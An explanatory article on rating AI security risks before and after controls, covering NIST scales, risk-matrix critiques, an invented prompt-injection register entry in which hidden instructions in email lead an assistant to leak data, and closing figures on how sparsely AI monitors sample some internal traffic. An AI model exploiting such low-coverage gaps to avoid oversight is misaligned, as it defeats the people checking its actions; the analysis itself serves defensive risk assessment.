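# Risk registers in AI security: rating likelihood before and after controls, and what a "low" residual risk can claim

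## How does a security team rate a risk before and after a control?

A risk register is a table of the risks an organisation has identified, with ratings, controls, an owner and a status for each. A control is a measure meant to make a harmful event less likely or less damaging; AI developers often call it a "safeguard" or "mitigation". Many security teams rate each risk twice. The pre-control rating, or inherent risk, describes the risk as if the listed controls were absent. The post-control rating describes the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the controls working. Teams often report the residual risk as a single word, such as LOW.

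Risk registers are older than AI security, and organisations have mostly added AI risks to the existing format. The Secure Controls Framework, a general security catalogue of 1,534 controls, includes one called *AI & Autonomous Technologies Likelihood & Impact Risk Analysis*. Under this control, an organisation defines the likelihood and impact of every AI risk it has identified, and should base both on the system's expected use and on past uses of AI in similar contexts.

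### What a register holds

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security guidance for federal agencies, and private firms may use it too. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) describes the risk register mainly as a means of communication between security staff, who know how a system can fail, and executives, who decide how much to spend on it and how much risk to accept. Staff keep a register for each important system, the organisation merges those registers, and senior executives read a short list of the most significant risks. A rating therefore reaches people who never saw the tests behind it. To keep the register short, an organisation can put its assumptions and reasoning in a linked "risk detail record".

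The sample register in that guidance has twelve columns: identifier, priority, risk description, category, likelihood, impact, an "exposure rating" that combines likelihood and impact, response type, response cost, response description, owner, and status.

A security team can only rate a risk if the entry in the description column includes a clear event. NIST gives "I'm worried about floods" as an example of an entry that nobody can analyse. A usable version includes a cause and its effects, such as a hurricane causing a storm surge that floods the data centre and damages critical file servers, so that the firm loses revenue. Similarly, "prompt injection" is a kind of attack, and a team can only rate it once the entry also includes an attacker, a way in, the data affected and the resulting loss.

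Organisations differ in which ratings they record. The sample register has one set of ratings, for what NIST calls current risk, on the reasoning that an organisation has nearly always done something about a risk before anyone writes it down. Organisations can add a residual rating and a target, which is the residual risk they would accept. In *Assess the likelihood of risks happening*, New Zealand government guidance on dns.govt.nz, the team first rates the risk as if no controls were in place, usually in a workshop with the business owner and other stakeholders. It is harder to define "no controls" for a system that never runs without them. If the team knows how often the event has happened before, it uses that frequency. According to the guidance, a team without that data should not assume the likelihood is low.

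Mozilla's *Likelihood indicators* defines likelihood as the chance that someone exploits a weakness in the service within a calendar year because a particular control is missing. This definition is useful because it specifies a time period, which the word "likely" alone does not.

### From naming a risk to accepting what remains

NIST divides the work into six steps: establish the context, identify the risks, analyse them, prioritise them, plan and carry out a response, and monitor the result.

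Establishing the context includes deciding how much risk is tolerable. Senior leaders state a broad risk appetite, for instance that email should be available for the large majority of the day. Managers turn it into a measurable tolerance, such as no interruption longer than five minutes during core hours. The team then writes risk scenarios, estimates the likelihood and impact of each, and ranks them by exposure, largest first.

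An organisation can respond to a risk in four ways: accept it, transfer part of the consequences to someone else (by buying insurance, for example), mitigate it with controls, or avoid it by not doing the thing that creates it. Some controls remove a weakness, some deter attackers, some raise an alarm, and some limit the damage after an attack. After mitigation, the team estimates likelihood and impact again and compares the residual risk with its tolerance. If the residual risk is still too high, the team looks for a further response.

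Some risk remains after controls are applied. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework for securing AI systems from the research organisation MITRE, defines this residual risk as the part that organisations must "accept, transfer, ignore, or manage through other means", such as contingency planning. An organisation that deliberately accepts a risk records who accepted it and continues to monitor it. Frameworks differ on who may accept which risks.

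### The NIST scales

Security teams can express a likelihood or an impact in three ways. A qualitative assessment uses words, such as low or high. A semi-quantitative assessment uses bins or scores whose values and meanings do not carry over to other contexts. A quantitative assessment uses numbers that keep their meaning and proportions outside the assessment, such as yearly probabilities and losses in dollars.

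In one of NIST's examples, the quantitative result is that a firm has about a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more in a year. NIST prefers quantitative methods but acknowledges that the data don't always support them.

The best-known scales come from an earlier document, NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30 Revision 1, 2012), which NIST still lists as final. Each scale has five levels, and each level has a word, a range within 0 to 100 and a single score from 0 to 10. The levels for attacks, accidents and impact correspond as follows.

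| Level | Range | Score | Adversary starts the attack | Accident happens | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | 96–100 | 10 | Almost certain | More than 100 times a year | Multiple severe or catastrophic effects |
| High | 80–95 | 8 | Highly likely | 10–100 times a year | A severe or catastrophic effect |
| Moderate | 21–79 | 5 | Somewhat likely | 1–10 times a year | A serious effect |
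| Low | 5–20 | 2 | Unlikely | Less than once a year, more than once in 10 years | A limited effect |
| Very Low | 0–4 | 0 | Highly unlikely | Less than once in 10 years | A negligible effect |

The impact levels come with examples but no dollar figures. A serious effect leaves the organisation able to perform its main functions, but much less effectively. A severe effect stops it from performing one or more of them, or causes major financial loss or deaths. Frequencies appear only for accidents, not for attacks.

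For an attack, the likelihood takes three steps. Assessors first judge how likely an adversary is to start it, from the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets. They next judge how likely the attack is to cause harm once it has started. A lookup table then combines the two into an overall likelihood. A risk matrix, which is a grid that turns a likelihood rating and an impact rating into a priority, gives the final level of risk:

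| Impact | Level of risk that results |
|---|---|
| Very Low | Very Low, whatever the likelihood |
| Low | Low, except that a Very Low likelihood makes it Very Low |
| Moderate | Moderate if the likelihood is Moderate or above; otherwise the same word as the likelihood |
| High | High if the likelihood is High or above, Moderate if it is Moderate, Low if it is anything less |
| Very High | Very High if the likelihood is High or above; otherwise one level above the likelihood |

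The grid treats likelihood and impact differently. An event of Very High likelihood and Low impact is rated Low, while an event of Low likelihood and Very High impact is rated Moderate. The ratings therefore can't come from multiplying the two scores, which would give both events the same result.

The method accounts for controls through another scale, which rates the severity of a vulnerability. Severity is Very High where no relevant control exists or is planned, High where one is planned, Moderate where one is partly in place, and Low where one is fully in place and "somewhat effective". It is Very Low only where the control is in place, has been assessed and is effective. Adding a control lowers the severity, which lowers the likelihood that an attack causes harm. The guide's template for attacks has a single column for risk, so a team that wants ratings before and after a control goes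 through the tables twice.

The 0–100 ranges are scores, not percentages, so a Low likelihood does not mean a 5 to 20% chance. NIST explains in a footnote that assessors assign a "likelihood score" from evidence, experience and judgement, and that it is not a likelihood in the statistical sense. The tables are consistent with this, since they use the same five ranges for impact, the severity of vulnerabilities and how widespread a condition is, and those scores are not percentages either.

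The accident column shows more directly that the ranges are not probabilities of an accident within the year. If accidents happen independently at a steady rate of *r* a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−*r*). Moderate covers one to ten accidents a year, which is a yearly chance of about 63% to more than 99.9%, but its printed range is 21–79. Low covers one accident in ten years to one a year, which is a yearly chance of roughly 10 to 63%, but its printed range is 5–20.

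The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* points out a related oddity in the lookup table for overall likelihood. The institute promotes quantitative risk analysis, so it has a side in this dispute, but its point is a matter of logic. An attack cannot cause harm unless someone starts it, so harm from an attack can never be more probable than the attack. Yet the table gives an overall likelihood of High to an attack with a Moderate likelihood of starting and a Very High likelihood of causing harm. By a count of the cells, the overall rating exceeds the rating for starting the attack in seven of the twenty-five combinations. A defender of the guide can fairly reply that scores need not obey the rules of probability, but must then stop reading the scores as probabilities.

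Assessors can use the numbers to rank risks and to separate risks that share a label. Two Moderate risks scored 30 and 75, for example, are presumably not equally urgent. NIST offers the scales as a starting point for organisations to adapt, and its own explanation of the semi-quantitative approach uses different ranges (0–15, 16–35, 36–70, 71–85 and 86–100). NIST also cautions that risk assessments are "often not precise instruments of measurement", and that a risk on the border between two bins has to go into one of them, which can noticeably change its priority.

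### A current template for AI risks

Aona's *AI Risk Register Template* shows what a risk register for AI can look like. Aona sells software that tracks the use of AI tools inside companies, and the template is a free download, not an official standard. It comes with thirty ready-made risks in eight categories, from staff pasting customer records into chatbots to autonomous agents exceeding their permissions.

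The team scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A score below 6 is green, 6 to 14 is amber, and 15 or more is red. The team then lists the controls, names an owner for them, and scores both factors again, assuming the controls work as intended. A risk that is still red needs more treatment, or acceptance by someone senior enough to own it. The team reviews red risks monthly, amber risks quarterly, and green risks once a year unless circumstances change.

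The likelihood scale uses frequencies. A 1 means the organisation does not expect the event within three years, a 3 means about once a year, and a 5 means monthly or more often, or that the event has already happened. The impact scale uses only descriptions, such as "material cost or reputational damage" for a 4.

In Aona's sample scores, seven of the thirty risks are red before controls and the other twenty-three are amber. After controls, none is red, twenty-eight are amber and two are green. In twenty-seven of the thirty rows, only the likelihood falls and the impact stays the same, so the improvement in this kind of register is nearly always a claim about likelihood. The scores are Aona's illustrations for a typical mid-size firm and don't measure how well any control works.

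One of the thirty rows covers prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content an AI system reads, so that the system acts on them. Aona rates both likelihood and impact at 4 before controls, which multiply to a score of 16. The suggested controls are cleaning and isolating untrusted content, filtering the output, limiting the data the assistant can reach, and testing with simulated attacks. With all of them working, the likelihood falls to 3 and the score to 12, which is amber and the highest residual score in the template.

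### An invented entry

The following entry and its scales are invented. A company has an AI assistant that reads employees' email and files. An outsider can hide instructions in an email or shared document, and the assistant may follow them and leak confidential data. The company's security team multiplies its ratings and colours the totals as Aona's template does.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The assistant leaks confidential data through prompt injection |
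| Attempts | About 100 a year |
| Before controls | Likelihood 4, impact 4, total 16 (red) |
| Controls | A filter on incoming content; a confirmation step before the assistant sends anything out |
| After controls | Likelihood 1, impact 4, total 4 (green, "LOW") |
| Evidence | 300 test attacks, none successful |

The team has also written down what its ratings mean:

| Rating | Likelihood: chance of at least one leak in a year | Impact: loss if it happens |
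|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $10,000 |
| 2 | 1–5% | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| 3 | 5–20% | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4 | 20–50% | $1 million to $10 million |
| 5 | Over 50% | Over $10 million |

Using these bands, the team puts the company's chance of losing between $1 million and $10 million at 20 to 50% a year before the controls and under 1% a year after them. The size of the loss stays the same. Since about 100 attempts arrive each year, the team is claiming a less than 1% chance that even one of them gets through.

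The total is green only because the likelihood is rated 1. With an impact of 4, a likelihood of 2 would give a total of 8, which is amber. Aona's row for prompt injection starts from the same two ratings but ends at 12 instead of 4, only because Aona judged the likelihood after controls to be 3 rather than 1.

Both registers start with a likelihood of 4, but the two scores mean different things. A 4 means several times a year in Aona's scale and a 20 to 50% chance of at least one leak in a year in the invented scale. Semi-quantitative scores lose their value outside their own context, so nobody can compare the two registers by their numbers.

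The NIST tables give a similar rating by a different method. With 100 attempts a year, the likelihood that someone starts an attack is Very High. If the team judges the likelihood of harm from an attack to be Moderate before the controls, the overall likelihood is High, and with a High impact the risk is High. If the controls reduce the likelihood of harm to Very Low, the overall likelihood and the risk both fall to Low. Reducing the likelihood of harm cannot bring the overall likelihood down to Very Low, because the tables rate it at least Low for any attack that is almost certain to start.

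Without its bands, the invented entry would contain only the scores 16 and 4, two colours and the word LOW. Many registers have no such bands. The NIST guide has none for attacks or for losses, and Aona has them for likelihood only. Fleming College's *Risk Score = Likelihood Rating x Impact Rating* has both percentages and dollar amounts, with a severe impact starting at $3.5 million. Its likelihood bands are slightly inconsistent, because the lowest rating covers both an event expected within 25 years and a chance of under 1%, even though one event in 25 years is about a 4% chance a year.

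## What calculations can ordinal ratings support?

The invented register and Aona's template both multiply a likelihood rating by an impact rating. These ratings are ordinal, meaning they give an order but no distances, so 4 is more than 2 but not necessarily twice as much. Similarly, the runner who finishes fourth in a race did not necessarily take twice as long as the runner who finishes second.

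Probabilities and dollar amounts support calculations that ordinal ratings don't. A 40% chance is twice a 20% chance, and multiplying a probability by a sum of money gives another sum of money. A firm with a 10% yearly chance of losing $500,000 has an expected loss of $50,000 a year, roughly its average yearly loss if the risk stayed the same for a very long time. Multiplying a likelihood rating of 3 by an impact rating of 3 gives 9, which doesn't represent an amount of money or any other quantity.

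### The order depends on the numbering

Even if a team accepts that a 9 means nothing by itself and uses the totals only to sort its risks, the resulting order depends on how the team numbered the levels. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists several ways to number the same five levels, including 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. All of them keep the levels in order, which is the only information an ordinal scale contains, so none is more correct than the others.

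On the invented register's scales, the smaller of two possible leaks has a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 3, and the larger has a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5.

| How the team scores | Smaller leak | Larger leak | Ranked worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply, levels numbered 1 to 5 | 6 | 5 | Smaller leak |
| Multiply, levels numbered 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 8 | 16 | Larger leak |
| Add, levels numbered 1 to 5 | 5 | 6 | Larger leak |
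| Multiply, levels numbered 5 down to 1, lowest total is worst | 12 | 5 | Larger leak |

The invented register uses the rule in the top row, which rates the smaller leak amber and the larger leak green. Under the register's bands, the smaller leak has an expected loss of at most $50,000 a year (5% of $1 million). A larger leak with a 0.8% chance and a cost of $15 million has an expected loss of $120,000.

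Adding and multiplying ratings give similar rankings. On a five-level grid, the two methods rank a pair of risks in opposite orders only when one risk's ratings total 5 and the other's total 6, although adding also creates some ties and breaks others.

No theory determines which rule a team should use. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, found no guidance on how to combine likelihood and consequence scores. Wall's example is a US Army matrix that weights likelihood by 0.4 and consequence by 0.6 without explanation. Wall describes the Army's scores as products, but the printed ones are weighted sums (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 gives the 4.4 in the worst cell). This matters because fixed weights can't change the order of products but can change the order of sums. A guest article published by Wolters Kluwer makes a related complaint about guidance from the UK's aviation regulator, where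 the numbers imply that a "remote" and "hazardous" event is twice as risky as an "improbable" and "major" one.

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel studied the oil industry's use of risk matrices. According to a 2014 summary in the Society of Petroleum Engineers' magazine JPT, *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, they searched an industry database and kept 30 papers, all from 2000 or later, that recommend risk matrices and include one. Twenty-five of the papers give worse risks higher scores, and five give them lower scores. According to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, Bratvold presented a drilling example in which the ordinary scoring ranked "severe losses" ahead of blowout prevention, and reversing the scale changed the order.

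Thomas and his colleagues also varied the width of the bands. The ranking changed with the width, except in one case, for consequences scored in ascending order. They knew of no established rule for choosing the width.

### Range compression and rank reversal

When a register defines its bands in writing, as the invented one does, a reader can calculate the range of expected losses that a single cell covers. In the cell with likelihood 3 and impact 3, the lowest expected loss is 5% of $100,000, or $5,000 a year, and the highest is 20% of $1 million, or $200,000 a year. Two risks whose expected losses differ by a factor of 40 can therefore get the same total of 9, an effect called range compression.

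Range compression is worse in a band with no upper limit. The oil industry study describes a matrix whose top category starts at $20 million. A loss of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost in the Macondo blowout, would get the same rating as a loss of $20 million.

Teams may also use only some of the cells in their matrix. *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases* (Smith and colleagues, 2009) found that likelihood ratings in industry matrices bunched towards the middle of the scale and that consequence ratings were systematically too high.

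A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order, an error called rank reversal. The two risks below could both appear in the invented register.

| | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Ratings | Total | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 19% | $900,000 | 3 and 3 | 9 | $171,000 |
| Risk B | 21% | $110,000 | 4 and 3 | 12 | $23,100 |

Risk B has the higher total, but A's expected loss is more than seven times as large. Assigning different numbers to the levels would not correct the ranking. The two risks have the same impact rating and B has the higher likelihood rating, so any rule that treats a higher rating as worse will put B first. The error comes from the bands, because A is just below the top of both its bands and B is just above the bottom of both its bands.

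Expected loss isn't the only reasonable measure of risk. Wall argues that a measure also has to include how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome. A small firm might worry more about a 1% chance of a ruinous loss than about a guaranteed loss with the same expected cost. Even so, few decision-makers would want to treat B before A, because their probabilities are almost equal and A's loss is about eight times as large.

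### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

The best-known mathematical critique of these grids is Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox concluded that typical matrices can "correctly and unambiguously" compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

A grid with two rows and two columns shows why the fraction is small. Suppose that likelihood and impact both run from 0 to 1, that each axis is divided at 0.5, and that risks are spread evenly over the grid. Any risk in the high–high cell has a product of at least 0.25, and any risk in the low–low cell has a product of at most 0.25, so a pair with one risk in each of those cells is certain to be in the right order. Products in the two mixed cells range from 0 to 0.5, so they overlap with the products in both of the other cells. The chance of drawing one risk from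 the high–high cell and one from the low–low cell is 2 × ¼ × ¼, or 12.5%.

The matrix will still put many of the other pairs in the right order, but a reader can't tell which ones from the colours alone.

Cox also asked what a matrix would need in order to agree with the underlying numbers at least roughly. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post that goes through the proof, gives his three conditions:

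- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a line that rises in both likelihood and impact can't go from a green cell to a red cell without crossing a cell of another colour, so a small change never turns green into red.
- Consistent colouring: risks of equal size get the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, because lines of equal risk slope downwards while the edges of cells are horizontal or vertical. Cox therefore requires it only for red and green.

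Under weak consistency alone, a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. A line of equal risk that crosses the shared edge leaves part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it, so some green risks are larger than some red risks.

If the axes have equal steps from 0 to 1, the three conditions together require the left column and the bottom row to be green, and rule out red in the column and row next to them. A three-by-three grid with three colours has only one valid colouring, with a single red cell in the top right corner. A four-by-four grid also has only one, with four red cells.

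The invented register fails even weak consistency, because a green risk can have a higher expected loss than a red one. Its prompt injection entry is green after controls, with a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 4. A risk in that cell could have a 0.9% chance of costing $9 million, for an expected loss of $81,000. A risk with a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 3 has a total of 15, which is red, but it could have a 55% chance of costing $110,000, for an expected loss of $60,500. Such faults are common in practice. Thomas and his colleagues found that most of the oil papers they examined had inconsistent colours, including red cells that were less risky than some yellow cells.

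### When a matrix does worse than chance

Cox's most serious result is that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that a random ranking would do better. This result requires a negative correlation between frequency and severity, so that more severe risks tend to be rarer.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain the result with a two-by-two grid in which the frequency of each risk equals a constant minus its severity. If the constant is 0.75 and both axes again have their boundary at 0.5, a risk with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35. The matrix rates it low because both values are low, and the product of the two is 0.14. A risk with severity 0.6 has frequency 0.15. The matrix rates it medium because its severity is high, but its product is only 0.09. The matrix puts every pair of one low and one medium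 risk on this line in the wrong order, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time, because all the low risks have products above 0.125 and all the medium risks have products of 0.125 or less.

Vatanpour and colleagues expect negative correlations between likelihood and impact to be common, because organisations have already worked to make the most serious events rare. If so, the problem may be worse for ratings after controls than for ratings before them. Most of the controls in Aona's template lower only the likelihood, so a team that applies the strongest controls to its highest-impact risks will make those risks rarer but no less severe.

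The researchers tested Cox's concern on twelve infections that patients can catch from blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. They judged the severity of each infection themselves. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81). The matrix clearly compressed the range of risks, since the largest risk in the low category was 1,000 times the smallest, but it still put the low and medium infections in the right order. A reversal appeared only when the researchers added four data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that Cox's concern is valid but had limited practical effect in this case, and that organisations should not abandon matrices wholesale.

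### Rating the same risk twice

Teams often use a matrix to rate a risk before and after a control, and Pickering's *Risk matrices* lists re-rating a risk to demonstrate that a control is effective among the common uses. Krisper's paper describes 24 problems with risk matrices, several of which affect this comparison. Krisper's research group develops a quantitative alternative, so it has an interest in finding fault with matrices, but most of these problems are easy to check on the invented register.

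A control can reduce a risk substantially without changing its score if the likelihood stays in the same band. Suppose a control reduces the yearly chance of a leak from 49% to 21%. The likelihood rating is 4 both times, and with an impact of 4 the total stays at 16, which is red. Now suppose another control reduces the chance from 21% to 19%. The likelihood rating falls to 3 and the total to 12, which is amber. Only the weaker control lowers the score, because its small effect crosses a band boundary.

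The size of the fall in the total doesn't show how much the risk fell either. The prompt injection entry falls from 16 to 4, a fourfold reduction, while its likelihood on the register's bands falls from at least 20% to under 1%, a more than twentyfold reduction. Krisper notes that a well-behaved risk measure should double when the risk doubles, and these totals don't.

Steps on the two scales also have unequal effects. If a team starts with ratings of 3 for both likelihood and impact, lowering either to 2 reduces their product from 9 to 6. One step in impact typically reduces the loss about tenfold, while one step in likelihood, from 5–20% to 1–5%, typically reduces the chance only four- or fivefold. A team that compares controls by these products would treat the two improvements as equal.

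Krisper also gives an example of rank reversal that doesn't involve borderline cases. A car leaks half a litre of oil every week, and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. On Krisper's four-level scales, the car gets a frequency of 3 and an impact of 2, which multiply to 6. The plane gets a frequency of 1 and an impact of 4, which multiply to 4. But the plane leaks 200 litres a year and the car only about 26, so a team that followed the scores would fix the smaller leak first. Krisper gives the car's annual leak as about 100 litres, which understates the reversal.

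### How people read a matrix

The mathematical critiques assume a reader who takes the bands into account. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested whether ordinary readers do, in two online experiments whose plans they had registered in advance. They used the likelihood bands of the UK National Risk Register, a government list of threats such as floods and attacks:

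| Level | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Over 25% |

Each band is five times as high as the last, so these bands are logarithmic. The impact scale in the register is only ordinal.

In the first experiment, 1,426 people from the UK read about hypothetical flood risks. The researchers randomly gave each person an ordinary matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high end, or a short paragraph of text. They then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two risks had its likelihood reduced more. The average scores were 7.60 for the ordinary matrix, 7.20 for the square cells, 7.75 for the growing cells and 7.21 for the text. Only the group with growing cells scored significantly higher than the text group, and the difference was small.

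The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels. Some people saw levels numbered 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the previous one. People with the 1-to-5 labels averaged 7.61 out of 18, and those with the larger numbers averaged 10.39. The advantage remained when the researchers left out the questions that people could answer by reading a ratio off the labels. So people who know that a scale is logarithmic still find it hard to use when its labels go up in equal steps.

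Even the better group got only about 58% of the questions right. The participants were members of the public, and most had no experience with risk matrices, so a trained security team might do better. Sutherland and colleagues caution that a label such as 625 could make a rough judgement look precise. They didn't test how best to show a risk before and after mitigation, but they list it as a question for future work.

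Colours themselves can bias decisions. A leaflet by the Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group behind these experiments, reports further studies in which people preferred changes that moved a risk from one colour to another. The bias was strongest among highly numerate people. A security team choosing between controls could make the same mistake and pay for a small improvement that turns a red cell amber rather than a large one that leaves it red.

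### What good design can fix

Many practitioners know these objections and still use matrices. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, argues that matrices promote discussion, keep a workshop on track and direct attention to the most important risks. Talbot sells software for building risk registers, but the argument is reasonable. A risk among the top ten needs attention, and whether it is third or fourth rarely matters. He treats the numbers as ordinal and says a matrix should inform a decision without determining it. He also considers it essential to describe the risk precisely and define each level clearly.

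Two of his arguments are weaker. He says that adding and multiplying the ratings give the same functional results, but the two leaks above are a counterexample. He also says that no tool can reliably compare more than a small fraction of random pairs. But a team with a probability and a dollar loss for every risk can put any pair in order, though its estimates, like the ratings, may be wrong.

Cox advised using risk matrices "with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments" rather than abandoning them, and Talbot quotes that sentence with approval. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how far to rely on a rating. Errors that are acceptable when a matrix helps a team decide what to discuss next would be unacceptable if the matrix were the only evidence that a control works.

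Some of the faults disappear if each band on both axes covers values five times as high as the band below it. Moving up one level on either axis then has the same effect on expected loss, so a team can add the ordinary ratings, or multiply labels such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, and get the same sensible order. Cells with equal sums cover the same range of expected losses. If two sums differ by at least 2, the risk with the higher sum is always at least as large, as long as neither risk is in an open-ended band. A team that leaves an amber sum between green and red will therefore satisfy weak consistency for bands that aren't open-ended.

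This design still has other faults. Each cell covers a 25-fold range of expected losses. When two sums differ by 1, the risk with the lower sum can have almost five times the expected loss of the other. A rating can also change after a small shift near a boundary but stay the same after a larger shift within a band. Narrower bands would reduce these errors, but only if the team could estimate likelihood and loss well enough to choose between the bands.

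When a single risk is rated before and after controls, ordinal ratings can show that its expected loss has fallen, provided the ratings are correct, the likelihood has dropped to a lower band and the possible loss is unchanged. The size of the reduction is hardest to judge at the bottom of the scale, where teams place many of their controlled risks. For example, the lowest band in the UK register includes both a one-in-a-thousand chance and a one-in-a-million chance.

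## What does a lower rating after a control claim about that control?

In the invented register, the security team rates the likelihood of a leak at 4 before its controls and at 1 after them. The team is claiming that the filter and the confirmation step cause this difference. The two ratings describe the same year with and without the controls, and nobody can observe both versions.

A claim that leaks fell from last year to this year is different, because the number of attempts can also change. If attackers lose interest and attempts fall from 100 to 50, leaks become rarer even if the filter does nothing. If attempts double, leaks may not fall even if the filter works well.

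The risk reduction factor measures the size of the claimed effect. It is the probability of the event without the control divided by its probability with the control. The team's bands imply a factor of at least 20, or at least 50 if the true probability without the control is 50%.

The controls work on single attempts, so the yearly figures are more useful when converted to a chance per attempt. If each of the 100 attempts has the same independent chance *s* of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in the year is 1 − (1 − *s*)^100. A yearly chance of 20% then corresponds to about 0.22% per attempt, 50% to about 0.69%, and 1% to about 0.01%. For the lower rating to be correct, the controls therefore have to make each attempt at least 22 times less likely to succeed, whether or not 300 test attacks are enough to show that reduction.

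### What "without controls" leaves out

By the same calculation, the pre-control rating of a 20 to 50% yearly chance means that only one attempt in about 145 to 450 succeeds. An assistant with no protection would probably follow hidden instructions more often than that, so the team must be assuming that other protections are already in place, such as the company's spam filter or the training that teaches the model to ignore instructions in documents.

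"Without controls" can mean no controls at all, only the existing ones, or all but the newest one. The table below uses assumed success rates for the invented company.

| What the team leaves out | Leaks per attempt | Chance of a leak in a year | Rating | Expected leaks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every control of any kind | 10% | Over 99.9% | 5 | 10 |
| The filter and the confirmation step | 0.4% | 33% | 4 | 0.4 |
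| Only the confirmation step | 0.04% | 3.9% | 2 | 0.04 |
| Nothing | 0.008% | 0.8% | 1 | 0.008 |

Measured by the yearly chance of a leak, the risk reduction factor is about 125 from the top row, 41 from the second and 5 from the third. The team could honestly report any of these, because each credits a different set of controls. The factor of 125 is also too small in one sense, because a yearly chance cannot exceed 100% and so does not fully reflect the difference between one leak a year and ten. The expected number of leaks has no such limit, and it falls by factors of 1,250, 50 and 5 for the same three rows.

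Practitioners of FAIR, the quantitative risk analysis method that the FAIR Institute promotes, object that the risk in the top row is undefined. Taken literally, the absence of controls would mean no passwords, no locks on the doors and no background checks on staff, and nearly every risk in the register would get the highest rating. In practice, a team imagines some controls removed and others still in place, often without recording which. Two teams that agree on all the facts can therefore rate the same system differently.

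Removing every control can also make the scenario pointless, because an outsider who can open the company's files without a password has no reason to hide instructions in an email. FAIR practitioners prefer to start from the current risk, with existing controls in place, and estimate how much a proposed control would reduce it. This corresponds to the second row of the table.

Auditors reply that a pre-control rating shows them which controls matter. Suppose the leak through prompt injection and a flood at a hilltop office both have a likelihood of 1 after controls. The leak is unlikely because of the controls, while the flood is unlikely whatever the company does. An auditor with time to test only a few controls needs to know this, and the post-control ratings don't show it. Inherent risk also has a narrower meaning in financial auditing than the one FAIR practitioners criticize. It is the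 risk before the auditor considers *related* controls, so the auditor can still assume that the passwords and door locks are in place.

This is a good reason to have a pre-control rating, but it doesn't justify one with an unspecified baseline. If the team doesn't say which controls it left out of that rating, an auditor can't tell which ones the low rating after controls depends on. Naming them also answers most of the FAIR objection.

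Leaving out one control at a time can also mislead the team. If two controls stop exactly the same attacks, removing either one alone changes nothing, so the team could conclude that neither matters. It would discover the mistake only by leaving out both.

### Coverage

A filter can only stop attacks that it scans. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the attacks it scans but scans only 95% of the traffic, and attacks are spread evenly over the traffic. The 5% of attacks it doesn't scan get through, as does 1% of the other 95%, for a total of 5.95%. The filter therefore reduces successful attacks about 17-fold, compared with 100-fold if it scanned all the traffic.

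| Attacks the filter scans | Scanned attacks it stops | Attacks that get through | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 1% | 100 |
| 95% | 99% | 5.95% | 16.8 |
| 95% | 99.9% | 5.1% | 19.6 |
| 95% | 100% | 5% | 20 |
| 99% | 99% | 1.99% | 50.3 |
| 50% | 99% | 50.5% | 2.0 |

With 95% coverage, even a perfect filter can't achieve a factor above 20. The invented team needs a factor of at least 22 for each attempt, so the filter alone could not justify lowering the rating from 4 to 1. Making the filter ten times better at recognising attacks barely helps, while raising coverage from 95% to 99% triples the factor.

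In the last row, attackers have found the gap. The filter may still scan 95% of all traffic, but if half of the attacks arrive through the other 5%, it only halves the number that succeed. A control's effect depends on the share of attacks it covers, but a company usually knows only the share of traffic.

Coverage also limits controls that detect harm without blocking it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses AI monitors to check how its own staff and systems use those models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of a report by the company, one monitor samples 25% of the traffic in which common coding agents could take an impactful action, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and about 0.02% of the rest.

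If the sampling is random, one harmful action in the first category has a 25% chance of being sampled, and at least one of ten such actions has a 94% chance. In the category with 0.2% coverage, the chance of sampling at least one of ten harmful actions is only about 2%, and it would take roughly 350 actions to raise that chance to 50%. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise a different risk rating all happened in traffic that it sampled at 0.2%.

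A harmful action that enters the sample can still go undetected. A further stage removes false alarms, and staff then review about 50 cases a week. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the same report, notes that this stage reduces false alarms about 185-fold but in two cases also discards most of the true detections. The rates multiply, so with a 25% sample, a monitor that flags 80% of harmful actions, and a later stage that keeps half of those flags, staff would see 10% of the harmful actions.

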